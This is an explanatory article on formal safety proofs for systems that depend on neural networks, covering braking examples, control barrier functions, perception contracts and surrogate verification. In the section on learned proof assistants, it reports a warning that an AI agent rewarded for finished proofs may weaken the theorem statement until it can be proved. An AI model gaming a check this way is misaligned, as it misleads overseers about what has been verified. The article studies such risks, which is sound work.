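# Formal safety guarantees that rest on an uncertified learned component

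## What does a formal safety guarantee promise, and what does it assume?

A formal safety guarantee is a proved statement that a system meets a safety requirement whenever a list of stated premises holds. The proof is mathematical, usually written so that a computer can check each step, and the checkable object that contains it is called a certificate. Computer scientists have produced such guarantees for compilers, operating systems and network protocols. Roboticists and AI researchers now want them for machines that use neural networks to see. Neural networks are programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following a programmer's rules. A proof about such a machine normally assumes that the network's output is accurate enough, and often nobody has proved that premise. The network is then called an uncertified learned component, and if it fails, the system can violate the safety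 requirement even though the proof is correct.

### A car that must brake

Suppose a car must stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. Ten times a second, a camera photographs the road, a neural network estimates the distance to the obstacle from the photograph, and a controller, written in a few lines of ordinary code, decides whether to brake. The car then moves, and the cycle repeats.

```
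state s → [camera g] → image o → [network h] → estimate ŝ → [controller π] → action u
  ↑                                                                             │
  └───────────────────────────── [car and road f] ──────────────────────────────┘
```

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) write this kind of loop as four equations in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. At step t the car has a true state sₜ, here its distance from the obstacle and its speed. The camera produces an image oₜ = g(sₜ, eₜ), where eₜ stands for everything else that affects the image, such as low sun or dirt on the lens. The network estimates the state as ŝₜ = h(oₜ), the controller chooses an action uₜ = π(ŝₜ), and the physics of the car and road determine the next state sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, uₜ). The requirement that the distance never reaches zero applies to the true state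 sₜ, but the controller receives only the estimate ŝₜ.

A guarantee for this car fits on half a page. Suppose that

- the car starts more than 25 metres from the obstacle and travels at no more than 20 metres a second;
- full braking takes at least 8 metres a second off its speed every second;
- the estimated distance never exceeds the true distance by more than 3 metres.

The controller brakes fully as soon as the estimate is 30 metres or less, and keeps braking until the car stops. The car needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop from 20 metres a second, and it covers 2 metres in a tenth of a second at that speed. Whenever the controller does not brake, the estimate is above 30 metres, so the true distance is above 27, and a tenth of a second later it is still above 25. Braking therefore always begins with more than 25 metres left, and the car stops in time.

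Longer proofs about real vehicles also show only that the requirement holds if the premises hold. Suppose low sun makes the network's estimates 10 metres too high. The estimate falls to 30 metres when the obstacle is 20 metres away, braking starts with 18 to 20 metres to go, and the car hits the obstacle at roughly 9 to 11 metres a second. The crash doesn't make the proof wrong, because one of its premises was false. A false premise doesn't always lead to a crash, since the same 10-metre error does no harm while the obstacle is still 200 metres away. Once a premise fails, the proof gives no information about the outcome.

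In the extreme case, nothing can satisfy the premises. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, retell an example in which a program for translating mathematics into the proof language Lean received the deliberately false step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The program declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false claim became a provable theorem. In much the same way, a braking proof that assumed a camera network makes no error in any weather would be easy to complete but would apply to no car that anyone could build.

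### Contracts, models and the world

Engineers use assume-guarantee reasoning to prove a real vehicle safe component by component rather than all at once. They write a contract for each component that lists the assumptions about its inputs and the guarantees about its outputs that must hold under those assumptions. If each component's guarantees cover the next one's assumptions, the contracts together yield a statement about the whole system. According to Peper and colleagues, vision-based systems are usually divided into an observer, which comprises the camera and network, and a controller.

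In the braking car, the controller's contract is that the car stops if the estimates are at most 3 metres too high, which a little algebra proved. The observer's contract would be that the estimates are at most 3 metres too high for specified kinds of roads, weather and obstacles. To prove that, someone would need a mathematical description of every image the camera might take and a way to reason about the trained network's response to each. There is no agreed formula for g. So researchers commonly prove the controller's contract and state the observer's as an assumption. The resulting guarantee depends on a requirement that the network may or may not meet.

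Even the parts that engineers understand well are too intricate to analyse exactly, because brakes heat up and tyres wear. A verifier therefore works on a simpler model that allows every behaviour of the real part and some extra ones. This is called over-approximation. The braking proof did this when it assumed "at least 8" in place of a real brake's complicated curve. If the model contains everything the real system does and every behaviour in the model is safe, then the real system is safe too. The drawback is that the model may contain a crash that the real car could never have, and the verifier will then fail to prove that a safe car is safe. The 3-metre error band is also an over-approximation. The network outputs one number for a given image, while the model allows any number up to 3 metres above the true distance.

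The guarantee depends on the real component behaving only in ways that its model allows, a property called conformance. Verification establishes mathematically that the model meets the requirement, and a computer can often do this conclusively. Validation establishes that the model allows everything the real component does, which requires someone to examine the component itself.

A formal model can do very well on verification and badly on validation. Tolmach and Klaus report a benchmark in which researchers asked the language model Claude for a formal model of Etcd's implementation of Raft, a protocol by which several servers keep identical copies of data. Claude returned more or less the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading language models, the formal models scored close to 100% on syntax but about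 46% on conformance to the actual code. For software, a known remedy is to translate the source code into the model mechanically, with a translator that is itself verified or tested. A physical scene, such as a wet road at dusk, has no source code to translate, so validation of g and of the accuracy of h has to rely on data. Peper and colleagues see a fundamental gap between what assume-guarantee proofs deliver and whether their assumptions hold in the deployed system.

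### Worst-case, probabilistic and statistical promises

The braking guarantee is worst-case, meaning that it covers every sequence of events the premises allow. But it is void if the network's error on even one image is larger than they allow.

A probabilistic guarantee includes probabilities in the model and proves a bound on the chance of failure, for example that a drive ends safely with probability at least 1 − β. It can allow for occasional bad estimates, but the proof must then assume something about how often they occur. Like the 3-metre bound, that frequency is a fact about the world.

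If the frequencies come from a finite sample of recorded drives, the guarantee is also statistical and carries a confidence level, because the sample may be unrepresentative. Peper and colleagues keep this confidence separate from the probability of safety. From recorded runs in an environment E, they build a model that has an interval for each unknown probability, wide enough to contain the true behaviour with confidence 1 − α. They then use a model checker, a program that examines every behaviour of a model, to show that any system inside those intervals is safe with probability at least 1 − β. For a new environment E′, they collect new data and compute a probability 1 − γ that the system's behaviour there still falls inside the old model. They can then claim, with confidence 1 − γ, that the system in E′ is safe with probability at least 1 − β.

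Readers can easily overlook the outer number, α, when they read the inner one, β. Suppose β is 0.001 and α is 0.05. In at least 95 of 100 such data collections, the procedure yields a model that covers the real car, and the bound of one failure in a thousand drives applies. In the others, that bound is unsupported. The recorded runs must also be independent samples from E itself. A guarantee based on runs on dry summer roads does not extend to winter roads, which is why the paper adds γ.

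### Learned parts that nobody has to trust

A neural network can help produce a proof without weakening it. Language models now write many formal proofs, and their mistakes waste computing time but do not get into the theorems. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a proof checker, a small program that is itself verified, rejects any invalid proof, and the model has to try again.

This arrangement has since worked at scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project run with the company Theorem, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Three weeks later, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) presented proofs about libsignal, the reference implementation of the messenger Signal's encryption protocol, in *AlphaProof Code*. AI agents at Google DeepMind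 generated about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specification and processor model. The checker verifies the proof, so a reader who wants to rely on the result can concentrate on reviewing the 26,000 lines.

People still have to review those trusted lines. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that proofs need no outside review but definitions, models and provers do, and that people should name the verified properties instead of calling software "formally verified". In Anthropic's project, for example, the proofs establish that programs built around 239 test entry points exit without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for inputs under 64 megabytes, in a modelled RISC-V processor and Linux environment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They do not establish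 that the libraries compute the right answers, and they depend on the models of the processor and operating system being faithful. If a language model also writes the specification and no one reviews it, the language model becomes a trusted component. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for finished proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement until it can be proved.

A checker can catch a language model's errors in a proof because the proof contains everything needed to judge it. The car can't check its camera network's output this way. An output such as "obstacle at 34 metres" includes no evidence that it is correct, and the car has no independent record of the true distance to compare it with. The controller therefore acts on the number, and the safety proof assumes that the number is correct to within the error its premise allows. Both networks are learned and neither has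 been proved accurate, but only the camera network's errors can make the safety proof's conclusion false.

### Two precedents from ordinary software

Unproved assumptions caused problems long before anyone used neural networks in formally verified systems. Two studies looked for bugs in verified software with no learned components and recorded where the bugs were.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs; a compiler that disagreed with the majority was probably at fault. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested both crashed and silently produced wrong code at some point. These included CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that its core translates programs correctly.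 They found six wrong-code bugs in CompCert's unverified front end, the part that first processes the C source. Two further bugs came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a 16-bit field; the assembler, which runs after the compiler, caught the faulty instructions. CompCert also crashed a handful of times. Csmith found none of the optimisation bugs that turned up in all the other compilers, and after about six processor-years of testing it had found no wrong-code error in CompCert's development version of early 2011.

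CompCert's PowerPC bugs were in the model, which is a premise of the proof, so not all of the compiler's bugs were in unverified code. Regehr, one of Csmith's makers, later tested CompCert again and wrote on his blog that confidence in the compiler still requires its formal descriptions of C and the x86 processor to be right.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs that keep data consistent across several servers. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in or around the shim layer, the small amount of code that connects the verified core to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two were in specifications. They found no bugs in the distributed protocols themselves, although they searched for them deliberately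 during more than eight months of work.

Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, a transport protocol that can drop or duplicate packets, and a duplicated packet could overwrite newer data with old. In Verdi, a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind could crash the leader, because a function generated from verified code ran out of stack memory. The proof did not model memory limits, so its assumption of sufficient memory was never written down. In IronFleet, the researchers changed seven lines to disable the handling of duplicate requests, and the program still passed verification because the specification did not require that feature.

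Fonseca and colleagues caution that three systems and 16 bugs are a small basis for generalising. In both studies, though, proof removed errors from the parts it covered, and most of the remaining errors lay where those parts met something the proof relied on as an assumption. By Fonseca and colleagues' count, the interface code typically ran to a few hundred lines, so software engineers could read it and test it thoroughly. CompCert's main developer also responded to the Csmith reports by extending the proof over part of the front end. A carmaker cannot read a camera's perception network in the same way, and the premise about the network covers every image it may receive.

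A safety guarantee can depend on a learned component at three points. Robot certificates such as barrier functions, which define a region of states the robot must not leave, typically depend on perception. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI combine a world model, a specification and a verifier, and their guarantees depend on the world model. Monitors that watch a running system often depend on a classifier.

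| Learned part | What it supplies | Premise the proof needs | Failure in the braking car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | A state estimate | The estimate is close enough to the true state | The network places the obstacle 10 metres too far away |
| World model | A prediction of what follows from an action | The real outcome lies within the predicted range | The model predicts a 25-metre stop on ice |
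| Classifier | A verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" | The miss rate is below a stated bound, or zero for a worst-case guarantee | The detector does not flag the obstacle, so the emergency brake stays off |

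## How do robot safety certificates depend on perception?

The braking car's proof needed only school algebra because the car had one obstacle ahead and one decision to make. For robots that steer, balance or fly, engineers often use control barrier functions as certificates. Such a function assigns each state of the robot a number, which is negative if the state is unsafe and zero or positive if it is safe. If the controller never lets the number fall too fast, the number cannot drop below zero. As with the car, the proof applies to the true state, but the controller receives only an estimate of it. The methods in this section differ mainly in how they allow for error in that estimate.

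### The barrier condition

Suppose the robot moves according to ṡ = F(s) + G(s)u. Here ṡ is the rate at which the state s changes, F(s) is the motion that happens without any command, and G(s) describes the effect of the command u. Let B be a smooth function with B(s) ≥ 0 on exactly the states that count as safe. As the robot moves, B changes at the rate a(s) + b(s)·u, where a(s) comes from the uncommanded motion and b(s)·u from the command. The barrier condition is

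a(s) + b(s)·u ≥ −α(B(s)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the safe set, B may fall quickly. At the edge, where B is zero, it may not fall at all.

B is a control barrier function if, at every safe state, some command satisfies this condition with some margin. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) restates the standard theorem that a robot starting in the safe set stays there if its controller satisfies the condition at every safe state and its commands don't change abruptly between nearby states. Engineers usually write B by hand, but some researchers now train a network to serve as B, which adds another kind of learned component.

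Take a wheeled robot that drives straight at a wall and must stay at least d₀ = 2 metres away. Its state is the distance d, its command is the speed v, and the distance shrinks at the rate v. With B = d − 2 and α(B) = 0.5B, the barrier condition becomes

v ≤ 0.5(d − 2).

The robot may drive at 2 metres a second when it is 6 metres from the wall, at half a metre a second when it is 3 metres away, and not at all at 2 metres. It slows as it approaches and never crosses the line. (This robot can change speed instantly. With real brakes, the speed would have to be part of the state, as it was for the car.)

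The condition usually works as a safety filter. Another controller, which may be unsafe, proposes a command, and the filter replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies the condition. Finding that command is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve in under a millisecond.

Solving it requires the values of a, b and B at the true state s, but the robot can compute them only at the estimate ŝ. If the wall robot overestimates its distance from the wall by 1 metre, the filter allows speeds up to 0.5(d + 1 − 2), and the robot stops 1 metre from the wall instead of 2. In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) simulated a quadrotor flying past an obstacle with an ordinary filter that treated the estimate as the true state. When they tripled the size of the possible estimation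 errors, the share of unsafe flights rose from 0.1% to 17.7%.

### A margin for estimation error

Dean and colleagues start from the quantity that must not be negative at the true state:

c(s, u) = a(s) + b(s)·u + α(B(s)).

The robot can compute c(ŝ, u) but not c(s, u). Suppose, however, that the estimate is never further than ε from the true state. Suppose also that a, b and α(B) have Lipschitz constants Lₐ, L_b and L_α. A Lipschitz constant limits how steep a function can be: between any two states, the function changes by at most the constant times the distance between them. Then, for any command u,

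|c(ŝ, u) − c(s, u)| ≤ (Lₐ + L_α + L_b‖u‖) ε.

So if the controller picks a command for which

c(ŝ, u) ≥ (Lₐ + L_α + L_b‖u‖) ε,

then c(s, u) is at least zero wherever the true state lies within ε of the estimate, and the original theorem applies. If such a command always exists, with a little to spare, B is a measurement-robust control barrier function. The right-hand side is the extra margin. It grows with ε, and it can also grow with the size of the command, because a robot that is wrong about its state may be wrong about which way a command will push it.

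For the wall robot, a is zero and b is −1 everywhere, so Lₐ and L_b are both zero. The function 0.5(d − 2) has the Lipschitz constant 0.5. The margin is therefore 0.5ε, and the speed limit becomes

v ≤ 0.5(d̂ − 2 − ε).

With ε = 0.5 metres, the limit reaches zero when the estimate d̂ is 2.5 metres. Where the robot really stops depends on the error:

| Estimate minus true distance | True distance at which the robot stops | Position relative to the 2-metre limit |
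|---|---|---|
| −0.5 m | 3.0 m | 1 m to spare |
| 0 m | 2.5 m | 0.5 m to spare |
| +0.5 m | 2.0 m | exactly at the limit |
| +1.5 m | 1.0 m | 1 m inside |
| +2.5 m | 0 m | at the wall |

If perception overestimates the distance to the wall by 1.5 metres, the robot ends up 1 metre past the limit. In this example, the violation equals the part of the error that exceeds ε. If perception overestimates the distance by more than 2.5 metres, the robot hits the wall while still moving.

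Engineers can also use the inequality in the other direction, to work out how accurate perception has to be. Dean and colleagues show that a robust barrier function exists if, at every safe state, the error stays below

½ max{ ‖b(s)‖ / L_b , (a(s) + α(B(s))) / (Lₐ + L_α) }.

The first term is large where commands have a strong and predictable effect on B, and the second is large where the robot would stay safe without any command. Perception has to be accurate in states where both terms are small, so Dean and colleagues propose collecting more training images there. They also point out that the theorem needs a bound on the error at every state, whereas machine learning research mostly studies average error. The result assumes that the robot can issue commands of any strength, although real motors have limited strength.

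### What the theorem assumes about the robot

The derivation uses no facts about how the network works, so the theorem applies to any network. For the same reason, the theorem can't be used to find the bound ε, which must already be known.

The theorem also assumes that each image determines the state. In Dean and colleagues' model, the image depends only on the state, and the network approximates an exact function from images back to states. The model leaves out the extra input that the car's camera had in the previous section, for low sun and dirt on the lens. If fog hides the obstacle, or two distances produce the same picture, the exact function does not exist. A single sharp photograph doesn't reveal the robot's speed either. Dean and colleagues leave sensors of this kind to future work.

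The safety certificate also depends on the Lipschitz constants, though this is easier to overlook. Dean and colleagues estimated them for their simulation as the steepest slope between neighbouring points on a grid. If the function is steeper somewhere between the grid points, the true constant is larger than the estimate and the margin is too small, even if ε is right.

When ε is large, there may be no command that satisfies the robust condition, and the optimisation then has no solution. Engineers therefore often add a slack variable δ, which lets the filter fall short of the condition by δ but adds a penalty of pδ², where p is a large weight. This relaxed filter always has a solution. However, neither the strict filter nor the relaxed one has been proven to meet everything the theorem assumes about the controller. Dean and colleagues prove that the relaxed filter's commands vary smoothly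 enough for the theorem, which they had not managed to prove for the strict filter. But they acknowledge that the relaxed filter "does not necessarily enforce the desired safety constraint", which the theorem also requires.

The slack often does little harm. Suppose p is 100 and another controller keeps commanding the wall robot to move at 1 metre a second. Because the cost is quadratic, the filter relaxes the condition slightly whenever it overrides a command, and the robot comes to rest 1 centimetre closer to the wall than under the strict filter. The danger is greater when no available command satisfies the condition. The slack then has to cover the whole shortfall, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the robot stays in the safe set.

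Dean and colleagues tried the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. The safe set limited its pitch angle and pitch rate. When every pitch reading was off by 0.2, only the robust filter kept the Segway in the safe set; the ordinary filter let it leave. They then trained an estimator on 800 images from a virtual camera and assumed an error bound of ε = 0.2. Again, only the robust filter kept the Segway safe. The largest estimation error in that run was 0.201, which slightly exceeded the bound but had no consequences.

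### Errors beyond the bound

For the wall robot, a small excess error causes a small violation. Other systems can fail much worse. In *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) construct a one-dimensional system whose safe set runs from −1 to 1. Without commands, the state drifts towards zero if it is within 1.05 of zero and moves ever further away if it starts beyond that. Commands have no effect when the state is exactly at the edge of the safe set. When they started the system at 1.3, slightly outside the safe set, and raised the estimation error past a certain level, the state grew without limit despite the measurement-robust filter.

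They propose a different margin, which depends on how strongly commands affect B and not on ε. They prove that with this margin the robot stays in the original safe set when errors are small, and in a somewhat larger set when errors are larger, up to a second threshold. A designer can build this filter without knowing ε, but needs ε to say which set the robot will stay in. For the wall robot, the new margin is a fixed reduction in speed, and a reduction of 0.25 metres a second gives exactly the same filter as the measurement-robust method with ε = 0.5. This is why the wall robot's violations stay in proportion to the excess error.

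Larger margins can also keep a robot from doing its task. In one of Nanayakkara and colleagues' simulations, a robot had to follow a winding route without leaving a corridor. With a large margin and only small errors, it stayed near the centre line instead of following the route.

Rober and colleagues compared several of these filters on the simulated quadrotor, with 1,000 flights for each filter. At the error level where the ordinary filter was unsafe in 17.7% of flights, two versions of Nanayakkara and colleagues' filter with hand-set margins were unsafe in 15.5% and 3.8%, and a version that adjusts its own margin was unsafe in 15.7%. Another filter, which looks for a single command that is safe at every state the robot might be in, had no unsafe flights, but it took about 45 milliseconds per step, compared with half a millisecond for the ordinary filter. Filters of this kind can also get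 stuck in front of an obstacle, because the robot should turn left from some of its possible positions and right from others.

Rober and colleagues' own two filters had no unsafe flights either. One computes the worst case for the uncommanded part of the motion and can then check whether its chosen command provably satisfies the barrier condition. The other replaces the worst-case computation with a small neural network and has no formal guarantee. They tested the network version on a robot dog that underestimated how far it had walked by up to 18%, and they added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. The robot avoided the obstacles in all 10 trials with this filter and in 7 with the ordinary one. They had measured the underestimate in earlier runs and added the sideways error themselves, so they could set the error bound ε to cover both. An engineer who uses a camera network in unfamiliar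 surroundings has no comparable way to choose ε.

### A margin set by an uncertainty score

In *ATOM-CBF*, Yun and Azizan (2025) increase the safety margin when the perception network receives data unlike its training data. Their first test used a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner. They trained a network on scans of small round obstacles to estimate an obstacle's distance and direction. They then ran the car 1,000 times with each filter against squares, triangles and stars, which were not in the training data.

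| | Ordinary filter, familiar circles | Ordinary filter, new shapes | ATOM-CBF with SCOD, new shapes | ATOM-CBF with ensemble, new shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 100% | 63.6% | 96.1% | 33.7% |
| Got stuck | 0% | 18.4% | 3.9% | 66.3% |
| Collided | 0% | 18.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Time steps with the true distance inside the predicted interval | – | – | 20.58% | 70.27% |

In a second simulation, a four-legged robot using camera images and the ordinary filter collided in 2% of 100 trials in clear, high-contrast scenes and in 97% in simulated fog. With either adaptive filter, it never collided in the fog. The ordinary filter can therefore fail almost completely on unfamiliar data, but it is unclear how much of the failure is due to shape, size or fog. In the first simulation, the new shapes were also much larger than the circles, and in the second, the foggy scenes contained a cube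 instead of a sphere.

The adaptive filters use Dean and colleagues' robust condition and compute a new ε for every measurement by multiplying an uncertainty score by a fixed ratio. To set the ratio, Yun and Azizan divided the actual error by the score for each item in a set of familiar data and took the largest result. They used two scores. The ensemble score measures how much the outputs of five separately trained networks disagree. SCOD measures how far a new input departs from the training data in its effect on a single network.

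Before taking that maximum, Yun and Azizan discarded items with unusual scores, about 15% of the set for the car with SCOD. When they put almost all of these items back, the ratio for distance more than doubled, and the car reached the goal in only 28.3% of runs. So the "worst case" in the margin is partly a tuning choice. The calculation resembles conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into error ranges. But they note that its guarantee does not hold when new data come from a different source than the calibration data, which is the situation they designed the filter for.

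The theorem applies only if the error on unfamiliar data never exceeds the score times the ratio. The last row of the table gives the percentage of time steps, across all runs, when the true distance was inside the interval. With SCOD, this was only 20.58%. The theorem uses one combined bound for distance and direction, but with SCOD's ratios that bound is only about 11% wider than the distance interval. The theorem's premise was therefore probably false at most time steps, but the car still never collided.

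So the theorem does not explain the safety that Yun and Azizan observed. Other features of the tests might explain it. If the network underestimates the distance, the true value can fall outside the interval, but the filter becomes more conservative. The barrier function in these tests requires that the robot not point towards the obstacle, so a robot can violate the condition from far away and still turn aside in time. The filter also treats each obstacle as the smallest circle that encloses it, which leaves free space between the points of a star-shaped obstacle. Yun and Azizan didn't test which of these mattered.

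The paper describes its results as empirical assurances that depend on the uncertainty score recognising unfamiliar inputs, and says that high coverage was not its aim. Both scores were very good at telling unfamiliar scans from familiar ones. But the theorem requires a prediction of how wrong the network will be about a scan, which is harder than recognising that the scan is unfamiliar. The ensemble did better at this, with the true distance inside its interval 70.27% of the time, but its margins were so wide that the car got stuck in two runs out of three. Whichever score is used, it is a second uncertified learned component, and the guarantee depends on it as much as on the perception network.

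### Perception contracts

A perception contract replaces the error bound with a set, M(s), of all the estimates that the perception system may return when the true state is s. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines a contract by two properties. Correctness means that the controller keeps the system in its safe region whichever estimate in M(s) it receives. Conformance means that the perception system's actual estimate lies in M(s) in every environment that the contract covers. Together the two properties make the system safe. As with the braking car, engineers can prove correctness but have no proof of conformance.

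Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, built such sets for a simulated electric vehicle that follows a lane. Its perception network, LaneNet, finds the lane markings in a camera image, and other software then computes the vehicle's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane. They divided the possible positions and angles into cells, from 40 in the coarsest version to 160 in the finest. In each cell, they fitted a linear formula to the perception system's outputs, which accounts for consistent errors such as reading slightly too far to the left. They then used a solver to find how far an output could be from the formula's value before the controller would break the safety requirement, and made that distance the radius of the permitted set.

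Correctness follows from how they built the sets. As a further check, they replaced the perception system with the sets and verified the controller's C code with CBMC, a program that searches code for violations of stated properties. The size of each set depends on the safety requirement, not on the network's actual errors. A cell can therefore have a complete proof of correctness even if the network's outputs rarely fall inside its set.

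This happened at the centre of the lane, where conformance was close to zero. The requirement was that the vehicle's tracking error must never grow. When the error is already near zero, almost any misreading makes it grow, so the permitted set is tiny or empty. When Hsieh and colleagues instead required only that the error stay below a fixed limit, the poor results at the centre disappeared, but those in the most dangerous combinations of position and angle remained. A low conformance score can therefore mean either that the network is inaccurate or that the requirement is too strict.

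Hsieh and colleagues measured conformance with at least 300 simulated images per cell. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, implies with 90% confidence that the true share of conforming images is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured share. In the finest division, several cells scored over 90%. The researchers warn against reading such a figure as the probability that the vehicle is safe, because the test images may not resemble the ones it meets on the road. The figure also applies to single images, so at ten images a second, 95% conformance still means one non-conforming image every two seconds on average.

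*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), a study of vision-based landing, assumes that real perception systems are unlikely to conform perfectly to a contract. The user chooses a target for conformance, a tolerance for sampling error and a confidence level, and an algorithm computes how many samples are needed. With the form of Hoeffding's inequality that Hsieh and colleagues use, a tolerance of one percentage point at 99% confidence requires about 23,000 images. Taking more samples gives a more precise estimate of how often the network conforms, without improving its conformance.

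### Correcting perception while the robot runs

The robot cannot look up M(s) as it drives because it doesn't know the true state s. Miao and colleagues therefore invert the contract by computing, for each estimate, the set of true states that could have produced it. The controller then acts as if the riskiest state in that set were the real one. This works if any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. In the wall example, an estimate of 4 metres might correspond to true distances between 3.5 and 4.5 metres. The robot would act on 3.5, which gives the same speed limit as subtracting ε from the estimate.

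Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected system stays in its safe region if perception conforms to the contract. They could not calculate the sets of possible states directly, so they trained a Bayesian neural network, which gives a range of answers instead of one, on about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates. The correction therefore depends on a learned component of its own. On data held out from training, the predicted set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The training data came from drives by a safe controller, so it probably included few examples of a car about to leave its lane or hit another vehicle.

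Miao and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car in front. Three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers made 54 scenarios. All 54 ended safely when the controllers received the true state, but only the 9 in clear weather did when the controllers used the perception networks. In the other 45, the car left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead. The team had deliberately chosen five kinds of extreme weather, so this failure rate is a poor guide to ordinary driving. With the correction, 33 of the 45 became safe, and the corrected drives took on average only 2.8% longer than drives with perfect perception.

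Miao and colleagues examined the logs of the 12 remaining failures and found that the true state had left the predicted set at some point in each one. The premise of their theorem was therefore false in these scenarios, and they add that any method of building the sets from data will have the same problem. The choice of controller also affected the results. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with a steering method called Pure Pursuit. The simplest of the three controllers used the same perception networks and learned correction but had no failures in its 15 bad-weather scenarios. Miao and colleagues don't report how often the true state left the predicted set in scenarios that ended safely, so it is unclear whether that controller avoided such errors or stayed safe despite them.

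## What is proved when a learned model stands in for the camera?

An error bound or a perception contract limits how far an estimate may lie from the truth, and the proof does not involve the images. Some researchers want to analyse the trained perception network itself, together with the controller and the physics. This requires specifying which images the network could receive in each state. Nobody can do this for a real camera, so researchers replace the camera, or the camera and the network together, with a simpler model called a perception surrogate. They then prove that the system containing the surrogate meets the safety requirement.

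### Which images can a camera produce?

A neural network verifier takes a set of possible inputs and computes bounds on the outputs. If the inputs are a distance and a speed, an engineer can describe the set with two ranges, such as 20 to 21 metres and 10 to 11 metres a second. A set of images is harder to describe. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of requiring a network to recognise every image of a car 5 metres ahead. Those images differ in the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road, and no known formula separates them from all other arrays of pixels. If the set included every array, it would contain random noise and photographs of empty roads, and no network could meet the requirement.

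For simple scenes, a verifier can work from geometry. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, describe a method that builds the scene from triangles and calculates what an ideal pinhole camera would record from each position. It took about an hour for the largest scenes, which had up to 800 triangle edges. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) computes how much each pixel can change when objects in the scene move in specified ways, then uses this to compute where the vehicle can end up. Such proofs apply to the scene as the engineers described it, without the dirt, glare and worn paint of a real road.

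### A generated runway

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) trains a network to generate the images in place of the camera. The example is a small aircraft that taxis at 5 metres a second with a camera on its right wing. A perception network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. The controller sets the steering angle to −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂, where the hats mark estimates. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centre line.

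The researchers took 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all on the same 200-metre stretch of runway, and reduced each one to 8 × 16 grey pixels, the format that the perception network uses. They used these images to train a generative adversarial network (GAN), which has two parts. The generator turns a state and two random inputs, called latent variables, into an image, and the discriminator learns to tell generated images from the simulator's. Training them against each other makes the generated images more realistic. The latent variables account for differences between images from the same state, such as whether a painted dash is in view.

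The proof then took four steps.

1. The generator was of a type that most verifiers cannot handle, so Katz and colleagues trained a plainer network, with four layers of 256 units, to imitate it.
2. They fed the output of this network into the perception network. The combined network has four inputs (p, θ and the two latent variables) instead of 128 pixels.
3. They divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angles that any state in the cell and any latent values could produce.
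4. From those angles and the equations of motion, they worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next, and so which cells could ever lead off the runway.

The result was that the aircraft stays on the runway from any sideways starting position, as long as its initial heading error is reasonably small. If that error is within 10 degrees, the aircraft also settles near the centre line within 16 seconds.

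These statements are about an aircraft whose camera is the generator. In the notation of the braking car, the network's estimate from a real image is h(g(s, e)), where s is the state and e the surroundings. Let ĝ(s, z) be the generated image, where z stands for the latent variables and Z for their permitted range. The proof carries over to the real aircraft if the equations of motion are right and, for every s and e that it may meet, some z in Z satisfies

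h(ĝ(s, z)) = h(g(s, e)).

This is the conformance premise again, and Katz and colleagues did not prove it. They measured a related quantity, the distance in pixel values from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. A distance of 1 corresponds to changing one pixel from white to black.

The measurement was useful for comparing generators. Katz and colleagues had also trained a second simplified generator by a different method, and it seemed to draw only the stretches of runway between the painted dashes. By this measurement, it matched the training images less closely. A proof about that generator would have been just as valid mathematically, but it would not have covered any image with a dash in view. But the measurement can't establish the premise, because it uses the images on which the generator was trained, all from one stretch of runway, and because two images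 with similar pixels can still lead the network to different estimates.

The range Z of the latent variables originally ran from −1 to 1. While analysing their first verification results, Katz and colleagues noticed that values near the ends often produced images with artefacts, so they cut the range to ±0.8. This hardly changed the distances to the training images. The cut is reasonable if no real camera would record such artefacts, but it also narrowed the set of images to which the theorem applies.

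### The emergency-braking benchmark

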